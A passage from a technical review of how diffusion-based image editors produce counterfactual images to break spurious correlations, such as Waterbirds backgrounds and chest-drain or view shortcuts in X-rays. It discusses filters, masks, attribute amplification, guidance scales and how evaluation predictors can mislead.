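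How often this happens depends on how much the classifier still uses the bird. Suppose its confidence is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the sum of the evidence from the background and the bird. For one classifier, a clear background contributes 4 and a clear bird 2. For another, the background contributes 6 and the bird nothing. Both have $z = 6$ on every aligned training image, so both have a threshold of 99.8%. The table shows results for an image of a landbird in a forest after an edit meant to change the background to a lake.

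| Result of the edit | Classifier that uses both | Filter | Classifier that uses only the background | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest unchanged, bird intact | landbird, 99.8% | discard | landbird, 99.8% | discard |
| Lake, bird intact | waterbird, 88% | keep | waterbird, 99.8% | discard |
| Lake, bird turned into a waterbird | waterbird, 99.8% | discard | waterbird, 99.8% | discard |
| Lake, bird halfway between the classes | waterbird, 98.2% | keep | waterbird, 99.8% | discard |
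| Lake mixed with forest, bird intact | landbird, 88% | keep | undecided, 50% | keep |

With the classifier that uses both the bird and the background, the filter decides the clear cases correctly but also keeps half-corrupted birds and mixed backgrounds. With the background-only classifier, it keeps only the mixed backgrounds, which are incomplete edits. Real confidences also vary from image to image, so a classifier that uses the bird a little would still push some good edits over the threshold, most likely those with the most typical lakes.

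Actual classifiers probably fall between these two. Dunlap and colleagues trained on a version of Waterbirds with 874 landbirds, all on land, and 265 waterbirds, all on water, so a classifier could label every training image correctly from the background alone. However, the classifier that Roder and Schweighofer trained without conflicting images got a third of its worst group right, so it must have learned something about the birds.

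ALIA's ablation, which compares training with and without the filters, doesn't show whether filtering discards usable edits. Filtering raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.2% to 71.4%, but the filtered result had a spread of ±1.9 points over three training runs. This suggests that filtering did no great harm there. The gains were 1.5 points on CUB (a collection of bird photographs) and 2.3 points on the wildlife photographs. However, the ablation tests both filters at once, and ALIA generates more edits than it needs, so it can replace the ones it discards. The appendix shows discarded images only from CUB, whose 200 species are not split between two backgrounds. A count of the intact landbirds on water that the filter discarded would be more informative.

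Michaeli and Fried reuse the CLIP filter but replace the confidence rule. Their method, SaSPA, keeps an image if a classifier trained on the original data ranks the correct label in its top ten. With 200 bird species, this tolerates a fair amount of background bias, because a sparrow on a lake can drop to tenth place and still pass. With two classes, the rule would discard nothing. Requiring the correct label to rank first would discard every image in the table that shows an intact landbird on a lake, whichever classifier did the ranking. SaSPA's rule also keeps images that closely resemble real ones. This matters less for SaSPA than for ALIA, because SaSPA draws new images from an outline and a reference picture instead of editing a photograph.

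Another kind of filter avoids the biased classifier altogether. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, test image classifiers on edited photographs. A language model changes one element of a photograph's caption, and an image editor makes the corresponding change to the picture. CLIP converts both images and both captions into vectors, and the filter checks whether the image changed in the same direction as the caption:

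$$S = \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

Here $\Delta I$ is the difference between the two image vectors and $\Delta T$ is the difference between the two caption vectors. An edit that moves a landbird from a forest to a lake and leaves the bird intact should score well, since the caption and picture both change from forest to lake. But if the edit also changed the bird's beak slightly, the score would probably change little.

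### How often people reject edits

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) audited edited images unusually strictly. They used InstructPix2Pix to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs, CelebA and LFW, while trying to leave everything else the same. Five annotators marked each edit as correct or incorrect. Following guidelines, they checked ten features, including facial hair, jawline and makeup, and whether the rest of the face had stayed consistent. An edit passed if at least three annotators approved it. Only 230 of 720 CelebA edits (32%) and 144 of 632 LFW edits (23%) passed.

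An edit could fail the audit either by changing too little or by changing the wrong things, so these figures differ from the edit success rates discussed earlier. Changing the apparent sex of a face is also more delicate than replacing the scenery behind a bird. Still, the audit shows how much unfiltered output can fail a careful check. Jung and colleagues trained classifiers on unfiltered edits made with the same prompts, and most of those edits would have failed the audit if they were of similar quality.

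After five people had filtered the edits, another five annotators checked those that passed. By majority vote, the sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the CelebA edits and 98.6% of the LFW edits. Three other attributes (blond hair, gray hair and smiling) were preserved on average in 96.0% of the CelebA edits and 93.8% of the LFW edits. Between 6% and 19% of the LFW edits therefore still changed at least one of the three, depending on how much the failures overlapped.

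The editor also tended to remove makeup when it altered feminine features. Most of the feminine-looking faces in these collections wear makeup, so Jung and colleagues added makeup to the list of features allowed to change. Otherwise annotators would have rejected edits just because the makeup had changed. An approved edit may therefore change both sex and makeup, and a classifier that reacts to it could be reacting to either.

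Other audits are larger or cover more kinds of edit, but they check less about each image. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 of their caption edits by hand and found that 89% made the requested type of change (92% for backgrounds). The other 11% were errors made before any image was edited. People also rated the finished images from 1 to 5. For edits to subjects, objects, adjectives and visual style, average scores were 3.6 to 4.1 for edit success and 3.9 to 4.4 for realism. A failed edit can still score high on realism, since an unchanged photograph would be perfectly realistic. The averages also don't show what share of edits failed.

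Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, had annotators choose whether the original or the altered caption better fit each of the 34,820 images in their dataset. Their editing technique makes the altered image share *attention weights* with the original. These weights control which parts of the picture each word affects, so sharing them preserves the layout. They suggest that this constraint also makes an image more likely to lack details from its caption, which is the same trade-off as with edit strength. Choosing between captions shows whether the named change is visible, but an annotator could choose the right caption even if much else in the picture had changed.

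### Newer editors

*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) scores whether an edit follows the instruction separately from whether it preserves the rest of the image. The benchmark has 1,080 instructions for 856 images, divided equally among nine types of edit, including changes of scene or background. To check whether an edit worked, GPT-4o answers a multiple-choice question about the edited image, such as "What is in the background?" On the unedited images, the questions yield the intended answer only 17% of the time, so most of the intended answers depend on the edit.

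To check preservation, the benchmark masks out the part of the image that was supposed to change and compares the rest with the original. SSIM compares local patterns of light and dark, while CLIP similarity comes closer to comparing content. Identical images score 1 on both.

| Editor | Background changes made | All edits made | SSIM outside the mask | CLIP similarity outside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
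| OneDiffusion | 35.0% | 29.8% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 43.3% | 32.3% | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| MagicBrush | 82.5% | 48.3% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| OmniGen | 85.8% | 60.7% | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 98.2% | 85.0% | 0.57 | 0.95 |

The success rate for background changes has improved greatly since InstructPix2Pix. If the rates in the table held for the round-number bird example, augmentation would reduce the original correlation of 0.90 to 0.51 with InstructPix2Pix and to about 0.02 with GPT-Image-1. This calculation is optimistic, because GPT-4o may answer "lake" even when some of the old background remains.

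Preservation has not improved in the same way. GPT-Image-1 altered textures, lighting and objects that the instruction didn't mention, and its SSIM was lower than InstructPix2Pix's. Its CLIP similarity was slightly higher, though, so it seems to redraw much of the picture while keeping the content roughly the same. This could be harmless for a classifier that distinguishes sparrows from ducks, but less so for one that distinguishes two kinds of sparrow. OneDiffusion has the best preservation scores but one of the lowest success rates, which is possible because an editor that leaves the image unchanged would preserve it perfectly.

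The preservation scores pool all nine types of edit, and in most cases the masked object covers less than a fifth of the image, so the scores are little help in estimating how often a background change damages the animal in front of it. To validate the scores, four annotators rated the output of nine editors, not including GPT-Image-1, on 100 examples. The automatic scores ranked the editors much as the annotators did, with rank correlations for preservation between 0.83 and 0.95. That supports using the benchmark to choose an editor, but it doesn't establish that the scores can identify individual corrupted images.

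More recent work still treats preservation as unsolved. In *FireRed-Image-Edit-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), the Super Intelligence Team at the Chinese company Xiaohongshu describes its own image editor. In the company's blind test of its product, annotators scored FireRed highest on consistency and Google's Nano Banana Pro slightly higher on prompt following. Still, the team writes that preserving identity "remains a significant challenge" with the standard training objective, especially for people.

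To solve this, the team added a training penalty, which a face-recognition network computes by comparing the edited face with the correct one. This works for faces because networks that recognize individual faces already exist. The team suggests that other networks could do the same for other objects, but birds would require a network that responds to species features and ignores the background, so a classifier trained on Waterbirds would be a poor choice.

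### Masks and their failures

If an image editor damages parts of an image that it should preserve, one remedy is to block changes to those parts. Chest X-rays show why this may be necessary. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. In the CANDID-PTX dataset, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease.

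Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, wanted test images with a drain and no pneumothorax. The edit therefore has to change the class and keep the spurious feature, the reverse of the bird example, but the obstacle is the same. They trained a diffusion model on 487,680 chest X-rays. When they used only a prompt to remove a pneumothorax, following LANCE, the model also removed the drain. When they removed signs of COVID-19, the markers showing the left and right sides of the body also disappeared.

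An existing method, DiffEdit, finds the area to edit automatically by comparing how the model responds to the old and new prompts. Its masks overlapped poorly with the hand-drawn outlines of the pneumothorax, with a Dice score of 18.4 out of a possible 100. Tuning the settings for each image, which requires already having the correct mask, raised the score only to 33.8. The masks often included the drain, sometimes instead of the pneumothorax, so they reproduced the correlation they were supposed to break. Hand-drawn masks avoid this, but DiffEdit allows no changes outside the mask and can leave a visible seam at its border.

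RadEdit uses two masks. The prompt strongly guides denoising inside the *edit mask*, and the program restores the original image inside the *keep mask* after each denoising step. Elsewhere, the model can make small adjustments, without following the prompt, to blend in the edited region. Pérez-García and colleagues applied a filter like the one in LANCE and were left with 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the real test set.

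An ordinary classifier scored 93.3% on real images and 17.9% on the edited ones. This could mean that the classifier relied on drains or that the edits were bad. The authors therefore tested a second classifier, which they had also trained to outline the pneumothorax and the drain. It scored 93.7% on real images and 81.7% on the edited ones, so most of the edits must have removed the pneumothorax convincingly. The authors attribute the remaining 12-point drop to a mild reliance on drains, but some edits could also have left traces of the pneumothorax. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

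Pérez-García and colleagues also measured how much editing damaged the anatomy. They edited healthy X-rays to add fluid to the lungs, then checked how closely a model's lung outlines matched the original outlines. The Dice score was 95.5 on the unedited images, 93.9 after RadEdit and 80.1 after otherwise comparable editing that used only a prompt.

RadEdit needs someone to draw its masks, and it assumes that the spurious feature and the class-relevant content mostly occupy different parts of the image. That assumption is reasonable for a bird and a forest, but if the spurious feature is the light falling on the bird, a mask that protects the bird also protects the light. The authors warn that the filter relies on a model that may itself be biased, and that it doesn't detect the artifacts from LANCE or DiffEdit.

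Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues (2024), in *Pinpoint Counterfactuals*, automated the masks and applied them on a much larger scale. They changed the apparent gender of people in photographs while keeping clothing and surroundings. One network finds the people, another finds visible skin, and an inpainting model repaints only the skin, with a prompt such as "A photo of a woman". They made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 photographs.

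As a set, these images resembled real photographs more closely than those from three other methods on FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of two collections of images (lower is closer). They scored 17.0, against 39.3 for COCO-Counterfactuals and 32.6 for images generated entirely from captions. Part of this advantage presumably comes from leaving most of each photograph unchanged.

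The mask limits where the generator can edit an image, but the generator still introduces biases and errors inside the masked area. It tended to give women makeup and men beards. When a photograph showed several people, it made them all the same gender. It sometimes distorted the faces of people who were not upright, and it occasionally added digital cameras for no clear reason.

Gender was also easier to recognize in the edited images than in real ones. A CLIP model identified 78.4% of the men in real photographs and 92.3% in the edited ones. For women, the figures were 92.8% and 97.2%. In images from a method that generates the whole picture, it identified more than 99% of both men and women. As Sirotkin and colleagues point out, their edited images come closer to the real figures. The remaining gap could be attribute amplification, or the inpainting could be giving a clear gender to people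 whose gender was unclear in the original photographs.

### Faint traces and patterns across the whole set

Pixels protected by a mask can still change. RadEdit, like many diffusion editors, works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns back into pixels. The keep mask protects the compressed version, so a bird inside such a mask would still pass through compression and decoding, which could leave differences too faint to see. If every edited image had these differences and no original did, a network could learn to tell edited images from originals by the bird alone.

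Quality checks are unlikely to catch such traces. Xiaohongshu's team used a special detector to remove generated images from FireRed's training data, because these images can pass standard quality checks despite overly smooth textures, uniform lighting and too little detail. Automatic scores based on human taste may even favor generated images. Sirotkin and colleagues applied three such scores, and on each, at least one collection of fully generated images scored higher than the real photographs.

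Inspecting images one at a time also misses patterns that exist only across the whole set. Suppose an editor adds reeds to 60% of the lakes it draws behind landbirds and to 40% of those behind waterbirds. Each picture looks plausible, since lakes with and without reeds are both common. An inspector who checked 40 edits of each class would find reeds in 24 and 16 of them on average, but samples of this size vary so much that the difference would be statistically significant less than half the time. In 950 edits of each class, the expected counts are 570 and 380, a difference far too large to be chance, and a network trained on all of them could exploit it.

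The change in makeup was easier to spot in Jung and colleagues' edits because it appeared in so many of them. An inspector looking for a weaker pattern would have to guess which feature to count. Checking a hundred features would not solve this, because about five would show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance, even if the editor edited both classes the same way.

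## What attribute predictors measure

An attribute predictor trained to recognize reeds can check 1,900 pictures for an excess of reeds in minutes, much faster than a person could by eye. Researchers train such predictors on real, labeled images, then run them on generated ones to estimate how many backgrounds changed or how many landbird images still show landbirds.

Only one of the three usual tests of a causal generator needs a predictor. Let $F(x, pa, pa')$ be the image that the generator produces from an original $x$ when the labeled causes change from $pa$ to $pa'$, and let $d$ be a distance between images. Then:

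$$\text{composition} = d\big(x,\; F(x, pa, pa)\big)$$

$$\text{reversibility} = d\big(x,\; F(F(x, pa, pa'),\, pa',\, pa)\big)$$

$$\text{effectiveness} = L_k\big(pa'_k,\; P_k(F(x, pa, pa'))\big)$$

Composition measures the distance between the original image and the model's output when no change is requested. Reversibility measures that distance after a change is made and then undone. Both distances are ideally zero. The distance is usually the average pixel difference or LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. For effectiveness, the predictor $P_k$ estimates attribute $k$ from the generated image, and $L_k$ compares the estimate with the requested value.

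An editor that changes nothing gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, as it does for preservation in GIE-Bench. Rasal and colleagues found a similar case when comparing generators on handwritten digits. DiffSCM, an older diffusion method, had about half the reversibility error of the next best generator. But when they asked it for a particular digit, a classifier found that digit in only 17% of the results, compared with over 97% for their own generators. If they drew the requested digits at random from all ten, an editor that did nothing would have scored about 10%.

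An image can score well on effectiveness because it shows the requested attribute value more strongly than a real image would. Attributes that nobody asked to change can also be exaggerated.

### Disease that becomes easier to see

Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, studied this with chest X-rays. They trained a causal generator on 62,336 images from the MIMIC-CXR collection, with labels for self-reported race, sex, age and pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall). In their causal diagram, race, sex and effusion are independent, so changing one should not change the other two. They give no results for age.

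The effectiveness scores are AUCs. For disease, the AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random X-ray with an effusion above a random one without, expressed as a percentage. Guessing gives 50, and a perfect ranking gives 100. The predictors make some mistakes on real images, so they should make about as many on images from a faithful generator. The table shows the AUC for each attribute after edits by three versions of the generator.

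| Edited attribute | Fine-tuning | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real images) | | 93.8 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | none | 68.9 | 99.6 | 94.2 |
| Race | hard labels | 99.0 | 99.7 | 96.4 |
| Race | soft labels | 98.7 | 99.5 | 94.3 |
| Sex | none | 92.4 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| Sex | hard labels | 97.1 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Sex | soft labels | 93.3 | 99.7 | 94.5 |
| Disease | none | 93.7 | 99.2 | 70.6 |
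| Disease | hard labels | 97.3 | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Disease | soft labels | 93.8 | 99.6 | 98.1 |

Without fine-tuning, the requested value has too little effect on the image. AUC for the edited attribute falls from 93.8 to 68.9 when race is edited and from 94.2 to 70.6 when disease is edited, while AUC for the other attributes barely changes.

An existing remedy is to fine-tune the generator against *hard labels*. Training keeps the predictors fixed and adjusts the generator until the predictors assign a high probability to the intended value of every attribute, including those the edit should not change. This repairs the edited attribute but also raises the scores of the others, an effect called attribute amplification. After an edit to sex, AUC for disease is 97.8, 3.6 points higher than on real images. The predictor ranks 5.8% of pairs in the wrong order on real images but only 2.2% after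 the edit. Changing the patient's sex therefore removed more than 60% of the errors in recognizing fluid, although it should have had no effect on the fluid.

The table can't show whether edits to race or disease also exaggerated sex, because the sex predictor's AUC is already 99.6 on real images and has almost no room to rise.

Xia and colleagues attribute the fault to hard labels, which are 0 or 1 even when an image is ambiguous. For example, an X-ray with a mild effusion has a label of 1, but the predictor gives a probability of only 0.65 because the signs are faint. When the generator changes the patient's race, the training loss still includes a term for disease, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the predictor's probability of an effusion in the generated image. This term is 0.43 at $q = 0.65$ and 0.05 at $q = 0.95$, so the generator can lower its loss by making the fluid more obvious, and sick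 patients end up looking sicker. Healthy patients end up looking healthier because the generator can also lower its loss by removing anything that resembles fluid from their images.

Their remedy is to use *soft labels* for the attributes that should stay the same. The target is no longer 1 but the probability that the predictor gave the original image, here 0.65. With the usual classification loss, the term becomes

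$$-0.65 \log q - 0.35 \log(1 - q),$$

which is lowest at exactly $q = 0.65$ and about two-thirds higher at $q = 0.95$. The edited attribute keeps its hard label, as does anything that should change along with it according to the causal diagram.

With soft labels, editing sex raises the AUC for disease by only 0.3 points, and editing disease leaves the AUC for race at 93.8. But the edited attribute is still exaggerated. After an edit to disease, the AUC for disease is 98.1, which is as far above the AUC on real images as it is with hard labels.

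AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks images, so it doesn't detect a change that shifts every image's score equally. Xia and colleagues therefore also compared a predictor's internal features for 1,000 real images and their counterfactuals. With hard labels, editing sex or disease noticeably shifted X-rays of White patients along the feature that tracks race, but this shift disappeared with soft labels.

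In the bird example, amplification would turn a sparrow moved to a lake into an exaggerated sparrow, while a generator that reproduced the training correlation would make the sparrow more like a duck. Amplification raises the bird predictor's AUC and the reproduced correlation lowers it, so an AUC close to the one on real images could result from the two faults offsetting each other.

### Training on the counterfactuals

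An exaggerated sparrow still has the correct label, so it may be harmless. To find out, Xia and colleagues reversed the test by training new predictors only on counterfactuals, as many as there were real training images, and testing them on real X-rays. The table compares the two tests for the edited attribute.

| Edited attribute | Fine-tuning | Trained on real images, tested on counterfactuals | Trained on counterfactuals, tested on real images |
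|---|---|---|---|
| Race | none | 68.9 | 56.9 |
| Race | hard labels | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Race | soft labels | 98.7 | 81.2 |
| Sex | none | 92.8 | 82.2 |
| Sex | hard labels | 99.8 | 79.6 |
| Sex | soft labels | 99.7 | 90.0 |
| Disease | none | 70.6 | 30.4 |
| Disease | hard labels | 97.9 | 88.8 |
| Disease | soft labels | 98.1 | 90.0 |

For sex, hard labels raised effectiveness from 92.8 to 99.8 but made the images slightly worse for training. Soft labels gave almost the same effectiveness as hard ones and an AUC on real images 10 points higher. Both versions use hard labels for sex itself, so the gain must come from leaving race and disease unchanged.

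Soft labels helped even more with attributes that the edit should have preserved. Race predictors trained on images with edited sex scored 92.4 with soft labels and 75.4 with hard ones. Soft labels did not help with race when race was the edited attribute. For every edited attribute, predictors trained on generated images scored well below those trained on real images, such as 90.0 compared with 99.6 for sex. The gap could come from the remaining exaggeration of the edited attribute or from generator artifacts. The test is also harsher than ordinary augmentation, which keeps the real images in the training set.

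The score of 30.4 for disease means that the new predictor usually ranked real healthy X-rays above real diseased ones. This is probably because most counterfactuals carried the opposite label from their originals but kept traces of the original disease status, so the predictor learned to associate these traces with the wrong label. Yet the predictor trained on real images scored 70.6 on edits by the same generator, so it recognized the requested value more often than not. The edited images apparently contained signs of both values. Effectiveness alone would have made these edits look partly successful, even though training on them produced a predictor that did worse than chance on real X-rays.

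### Guidance strengthens every attribute

Diffusion models can amplify attributes even without fine-tuning against predictors. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the guidance scale $\omega$, which equals $1 + w$ in the formula given earlier, so $\omega = 1$ means no extra guidance. Here the condition $c$ encodes all the attributes instead of a prompt. If someone changes a patient's sex, $c$ contains the new sex together with the old race and disease status, and $\omega$ multiplies the influence of all three.

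With guidance, the model generates images with probability proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^\omega$. Suppose two candidate images differ only in how clearly they show an effusion, with $p(c \mid x)$ equal to 0.95 for the clearer one and 0.65 for the other. Without extra guidance ($\omega = 1$), the model is 1.5 times as likely to generate the clearer image. At $\omega = 3$, it is 3.1 times as likely to do so, even if the edit had nothing to do with the disease.

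Factored guidance splits the attributes into groups and gives each its own scale. The usual split has two groups. The affected group, $c_{\text{aff}}$, contains the edited attribute and whatever it influences, and the invariant group, $c_{\text{inv}}$, contains the rest. In each, the entries for the other group are blank:

$$\epsilon_{\text{FCFG}} = \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing) + \omega_{\text{aff}}\big[\epsilon(x_t, c_{\text{aff}}) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big] + \omega_{\text{inv}}\big[\epsilon(x_t, c_{\text{inv}}) - \epsilon(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

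Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised image, and $\varnothing$ is a condition with every entry blank. The method doesn't require retraining the diffusion model, provided the model encodes each attribute separately, but it runs the network three times per denoising step instead of twice.

Xia and colleagues tested it on 1,500 images from MIMIC-CXR, with $\omega = 3$ for ordinary guidance and with $\omega_{\text{aff}} = 3$ and $\omega_{\text{inv}} = 1.2$ for factored guidance. These are the AUCs, with the predictors' scores on real images for comparison:

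| Edited attribute | Guidance | Race | Sex | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real images) | | 86.4 | 99.1 | 93.8 |
| Sex | none | 75.6 | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| Sex | ordinary | 92.9 | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| Sex | factored | 74.5 | 100.0 | 89.4 |
| Disease | none | 78.3 | 94.6 | 80.8 |
| Disease | ordinary | 93.8 | 99.9 | 98.6 |
| Disease | factored | 79.3 | 95.2 | 99.6 |

When the edit changes sex, ordinary guidance raises AUC for disease by 10.7 points and for race by 17.3. With factored guidance, they change by +0.6 and −1.1 points, and the edit to sex is just as effective. The unintended changes are sometimes visible in the images. In mammograms, strong ordinary guidance added circular skin markers when the edit was supposed to change only breast density. In face photographs, edits meant to add a smile also made people look older and could add glasses.

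However, all these changes are relative to the same diffusion model without guidance, which already loses some of each attribute. After an edit to sex, its images give an AUC of 75.6 for race, compared with 86.4 for real images. Factored guidance lowers this slightly further, to 74.5. Ordinary guidance at a milder $\omega = 1.5$ comes closer to the real figures, with 82.4 for race and 95.7 for disease, although the edit to sex is a little less effective. Some of the increase that counts as amplification relative to the unguided model therefore restores what that model lost. The real figures may come from a different selection of test images, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap in race AUC between factored guidance and real images is large.

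The choice of baseline also distorts the comparison with soft labels. For edits to sex, the 2026 results list an unwanted change of 5.7 points for soft-label fine-tuning and 0.6 for factored guidance. The 5.7 is the difference between the disease AUC that Xia and colleagues reported for soft labels in 2024 (94.5) and the unguided diffusion model's AUC (88.8). Compared with real images, the soft-label AUC was only 0.3 points too high, while the AUC for factored guidance is 4.4 points too low. This removes the apparent advantage of factored guidance, but it doesn't prove that soft labels are better, because the experiments used different image sizes and predictors.

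### Factored guidance under a strong correlation

The derivation of factored guidance assumes that the groups are independent given the noisy image $x_t$. This assumption is fairly plausible in MIMIC-CXR, where race has correlations of only 0.12 with sex and −0.15 with disease. It fails in the bird example when the noise is strong. An image that is mostly noise contains almost no information about the bird or the background, so the two remain as correlated as in the training data.

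This could make factored guidance counterproductive for breaking a correlation. In the round-number training set, 950 of the 1,000 pictures on water show waterbirds, so a term for "water" alone pulls the image toward a typical picture of water, which includes a waterbird. A high $\omega_{\text{aff}}$ strengthens that pull. The term for "landbird" pulls the other way, but with a lower scale. Ordinary guidance uses a single term for "landbird on water", which refers to the right combination even if the training set has few examples of it. Xia and colleagues advise putting strongly entangled attributes in the same group, but grouping the bird with the background here would be the same as using ordinary guidance.

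The face photographs offer some evidence of this. In CelebA-HQ, the labels "male" and "young" have a correlation of −0.33. Xia and colleagues treat the labels as independent because they consider the correlation an accident of the dataset. When they edited age with $\omega_{\text{aff}} = 2.5$ and no extra guidance for the other attributes, the AUC for sex fell from 95.7 to 85.9. The edits apparently changed some people's sex along with their age, as one would expect if the generator had learned the correlation.

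Raising $\omega_{\text{inv}}$ to 1.5 brought AUC for sex back to 96.4. The correction may have restored each person's sex, or it may have exaggerated it in some faces enough to offset the errors in others. The average could be the same either way. Xia and colleagues also treat a lower AUC for unedited attributes as better when they compare methods, even when the change is negative. But a fall of 1.5 points means the attribute has become harder to recognize, which isn't an improvement on a rise of 0.4.

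### Keeping the rest of the picture

Even if guidance affects only the right attributes, the generator has to preserve everything that has no label. Rasal and colleagues worked on this problem by changing how a diffusion model infers the hidden factors. The usual method runs denoising backwards to produce a noise pattern the size of the image. This pattern mostly records layout and fine structure, and each denoising step alters it, so the person's identity can change.

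*Semantic abduction* adds a separate code, a short list of numbers that describe the original image's high-level content. An encoder produces this code from the image, and the model receives it unchanged at every denoising step. On 64 × 64 pixel face photographs, preservation was measured as the LPIPS distance between an edited image and a reconstruction of the original. For edits that added or removed glasses at $\omega = 2$, the code reduced this distance from 0.171 to 0.096, but effectiveness, measured as an F1 score, fell from 99.1 to 96.9.

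Guidance has the opposite effect. Without it, the version that uses only the noise pattern had an F1 score of 94.1 and a distance of 0.119. At $\omega = 3$, the F1 score was 99.3 and the distance was 0.197. Most of the gain in F1 had come by $\omega = 2$, but the distance kept growing after that.

But semantic abduction doesn't prevent amplification, because the same guidance scale still applies to every attribute. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, adding or removing smiles at $\omega = 3$ raised AUC for sex by 3.0 points with both ordinary guidance and Rasal and colleagues' method. Rasal and colleagues' method did recover the original image better when the edit was undone.

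The training correlations also affected the early experiments by Rasal and colleagues. When they edited smiles, the generator sometimes removed hair or glasses. They addressed this by giving the generator four more labels (male, lipstick, bald and hat) and keeping them fixed during edits. This requires knowing which attributes are entangled and having labels for them.

In their handwritten digits, by contrast, a program can measure the slant and thickness of a stroke directly. When they edited slant, raising $\omega$ from 1 to 3 reduced the error in thickness by about a third. If the generator had exaggerated thickness, the measured value would have overshot the requested one and the error would have grown. This may be because thickness is a number. Strengthening the condition "3 pixels thick" concentrates the images around 3 pixels, whereas strengthening "has an effusion" favors ever clearer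 effusions. Amplification may therefore be mainly a problem for yes-or-no attributes such as landbird or waterbird.

### High scores from unrealistic images

Recent results show that effectiveness and realism can diverge widely. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026), Xing, Rasal and colleagues present RadCF, a generator for chest X-rays. It learns a continuous path between a compressed image and noise, which it can follow in both directions. It can also adapt a model trained on one hospital's images to another's. After adaptation with 5% of the second hospital's images, RadCF changed the *view* (whether the X-rays passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front) in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% when trained from scratch on the same 5%.

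Xing and colleagues compared RadCF with three other generators, including one of the same type as in the 2024 study, again fine-tuned against predictors. When asked to add or remove an effusion, that generator succeeded in 99.1% of cases and RadCF in only 65.9%. But the fine-tuned generator's images were by far the least realistic. Their score on KID, another measure of the distance between two collections of images, was about 15 times RadCF's.

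The generator with the highest effectiveness on the edited attribute also changed attributes that should have stayed the same. The predicted sex matched the original in 77.1% of its images, compared with at least 96.8% for the other generators. The predicted age was wrong by 14.7 years on average, compared with about 6 for the other generators and 5 on real X-rays.

SDXL, a general image generator that follows text prompts, showed a similar pattern in a separate test on 1,000 X-rays. It had the highest success rate for effusions of the four methods, 77.6%, but the predicted sex matched in only 68.0% of its images. RadEdit, which uses masks, succeeded in 56.6% of cases, and the predicted sex matched in 97.2%. SDXL also had the best composition score of the four, so that score would not have revealed the damage. Composition measures how well a method reconstructs an X-ray when nothing is changed,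 and SDXL can do this well while still altering much of the image during an edit.

### When the predictor is wrong

Xing and colleagues conclude that a single success rate is meaningful only in relation to the predictor used to measure it. When they evaluated the same edited X-rays with six publicly available models, RadCF's success rate at flipping the effusion ranged from 32.0% to 47.2%. The generators ranked broadly the same across the models, so comparisons between methods are fairly safe, at least for effusions, because only one outside model was available for the other attributes.

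The spread in success rates affects the estimate of how much correlation remains after augmentation. If these were background edits on the round-number bird data, a success rate of 32.0% would leave a correlation of 0.61, and a rate of 47.2% would leave 0.48.

Researchers can correct for a predictor's random errors if they know its error rates. If a background predictor is right 90% of the time on both land and water, and 70% of edits succeed, it will label $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1$, or 66%, of the images with the new background. Researchers can then calculate the 70% from the 66%. But this only works if the predictor is as accurate on edited images as on real ones, which is doubtful if it was trained on biased data.

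Suppose a background predictor trained on Waterbirds relies partly on the bird. It predicts "water" for 99% of waterbirds on lakes but only 60% of landbirds on lakes. One generator changes every background to a lake and leaves every landbird intact, so its effectiveness is 60%. Another also changes every background to a lake but turns half of the landbirds into waterbirds. Its effectiveness is 79.5%, because the predictor outputs "water" more often when the bird is a waterbird. The second generator scores higher even though it is worse, and fine-tuning against this predictor would push a generator toward corrupting the birds.

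Soft labels don't solve this. Suppose the bird predictor relies partly on the background and assigns a sparrow in a forest a 0.99 probability of being a landbird. If an edit replaced the forest with a lake and left the bird unchanged, the probability might fall to 0.7. Fine-tuning would then train the generator to bring it back to 0.99, which it could do by leaving some of the forest in place or by exaggerating the sparrow.

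Xing and colleagues reduce this kind of confusion by splitting the data. In chest X-rays, disease correlates with the view, so they trained a separate effusion predictor for each view, where differences in view can't help predict the disease. Doing the same for Waterbirds would mean training one bird predictor on land images and another on water images. The land predictor would train on 3,498 landbirds but only 56 waterbirds.

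They also used RadCF to test whether disease classifiers rely on the view. They trained ten classifiers on data with increasingly strong correlations between view and effusion, then changed the view of test images and counted how often each classifier's diagnosis changed. The rate rose from 11% with no correlation to 47% with the strongest, while AUC on real images stayed between 72 and 84. Adding RadCF's counterfactuals to the training data kept the rate low. Under the strongest correlation, it was 11.5% with the counterfactuals and 59.3% without them.

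This suggests that augmentation can work when the edits are good, and RadCF changed the view in 99.6% of cases in the main comparison. But the same generator produced the view changes used to train and test the classifiers. A classifier that used the source as a shortcut could therefore pass this test and still rely on the view in real X-rays.

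## What planted correlations reveal about generators

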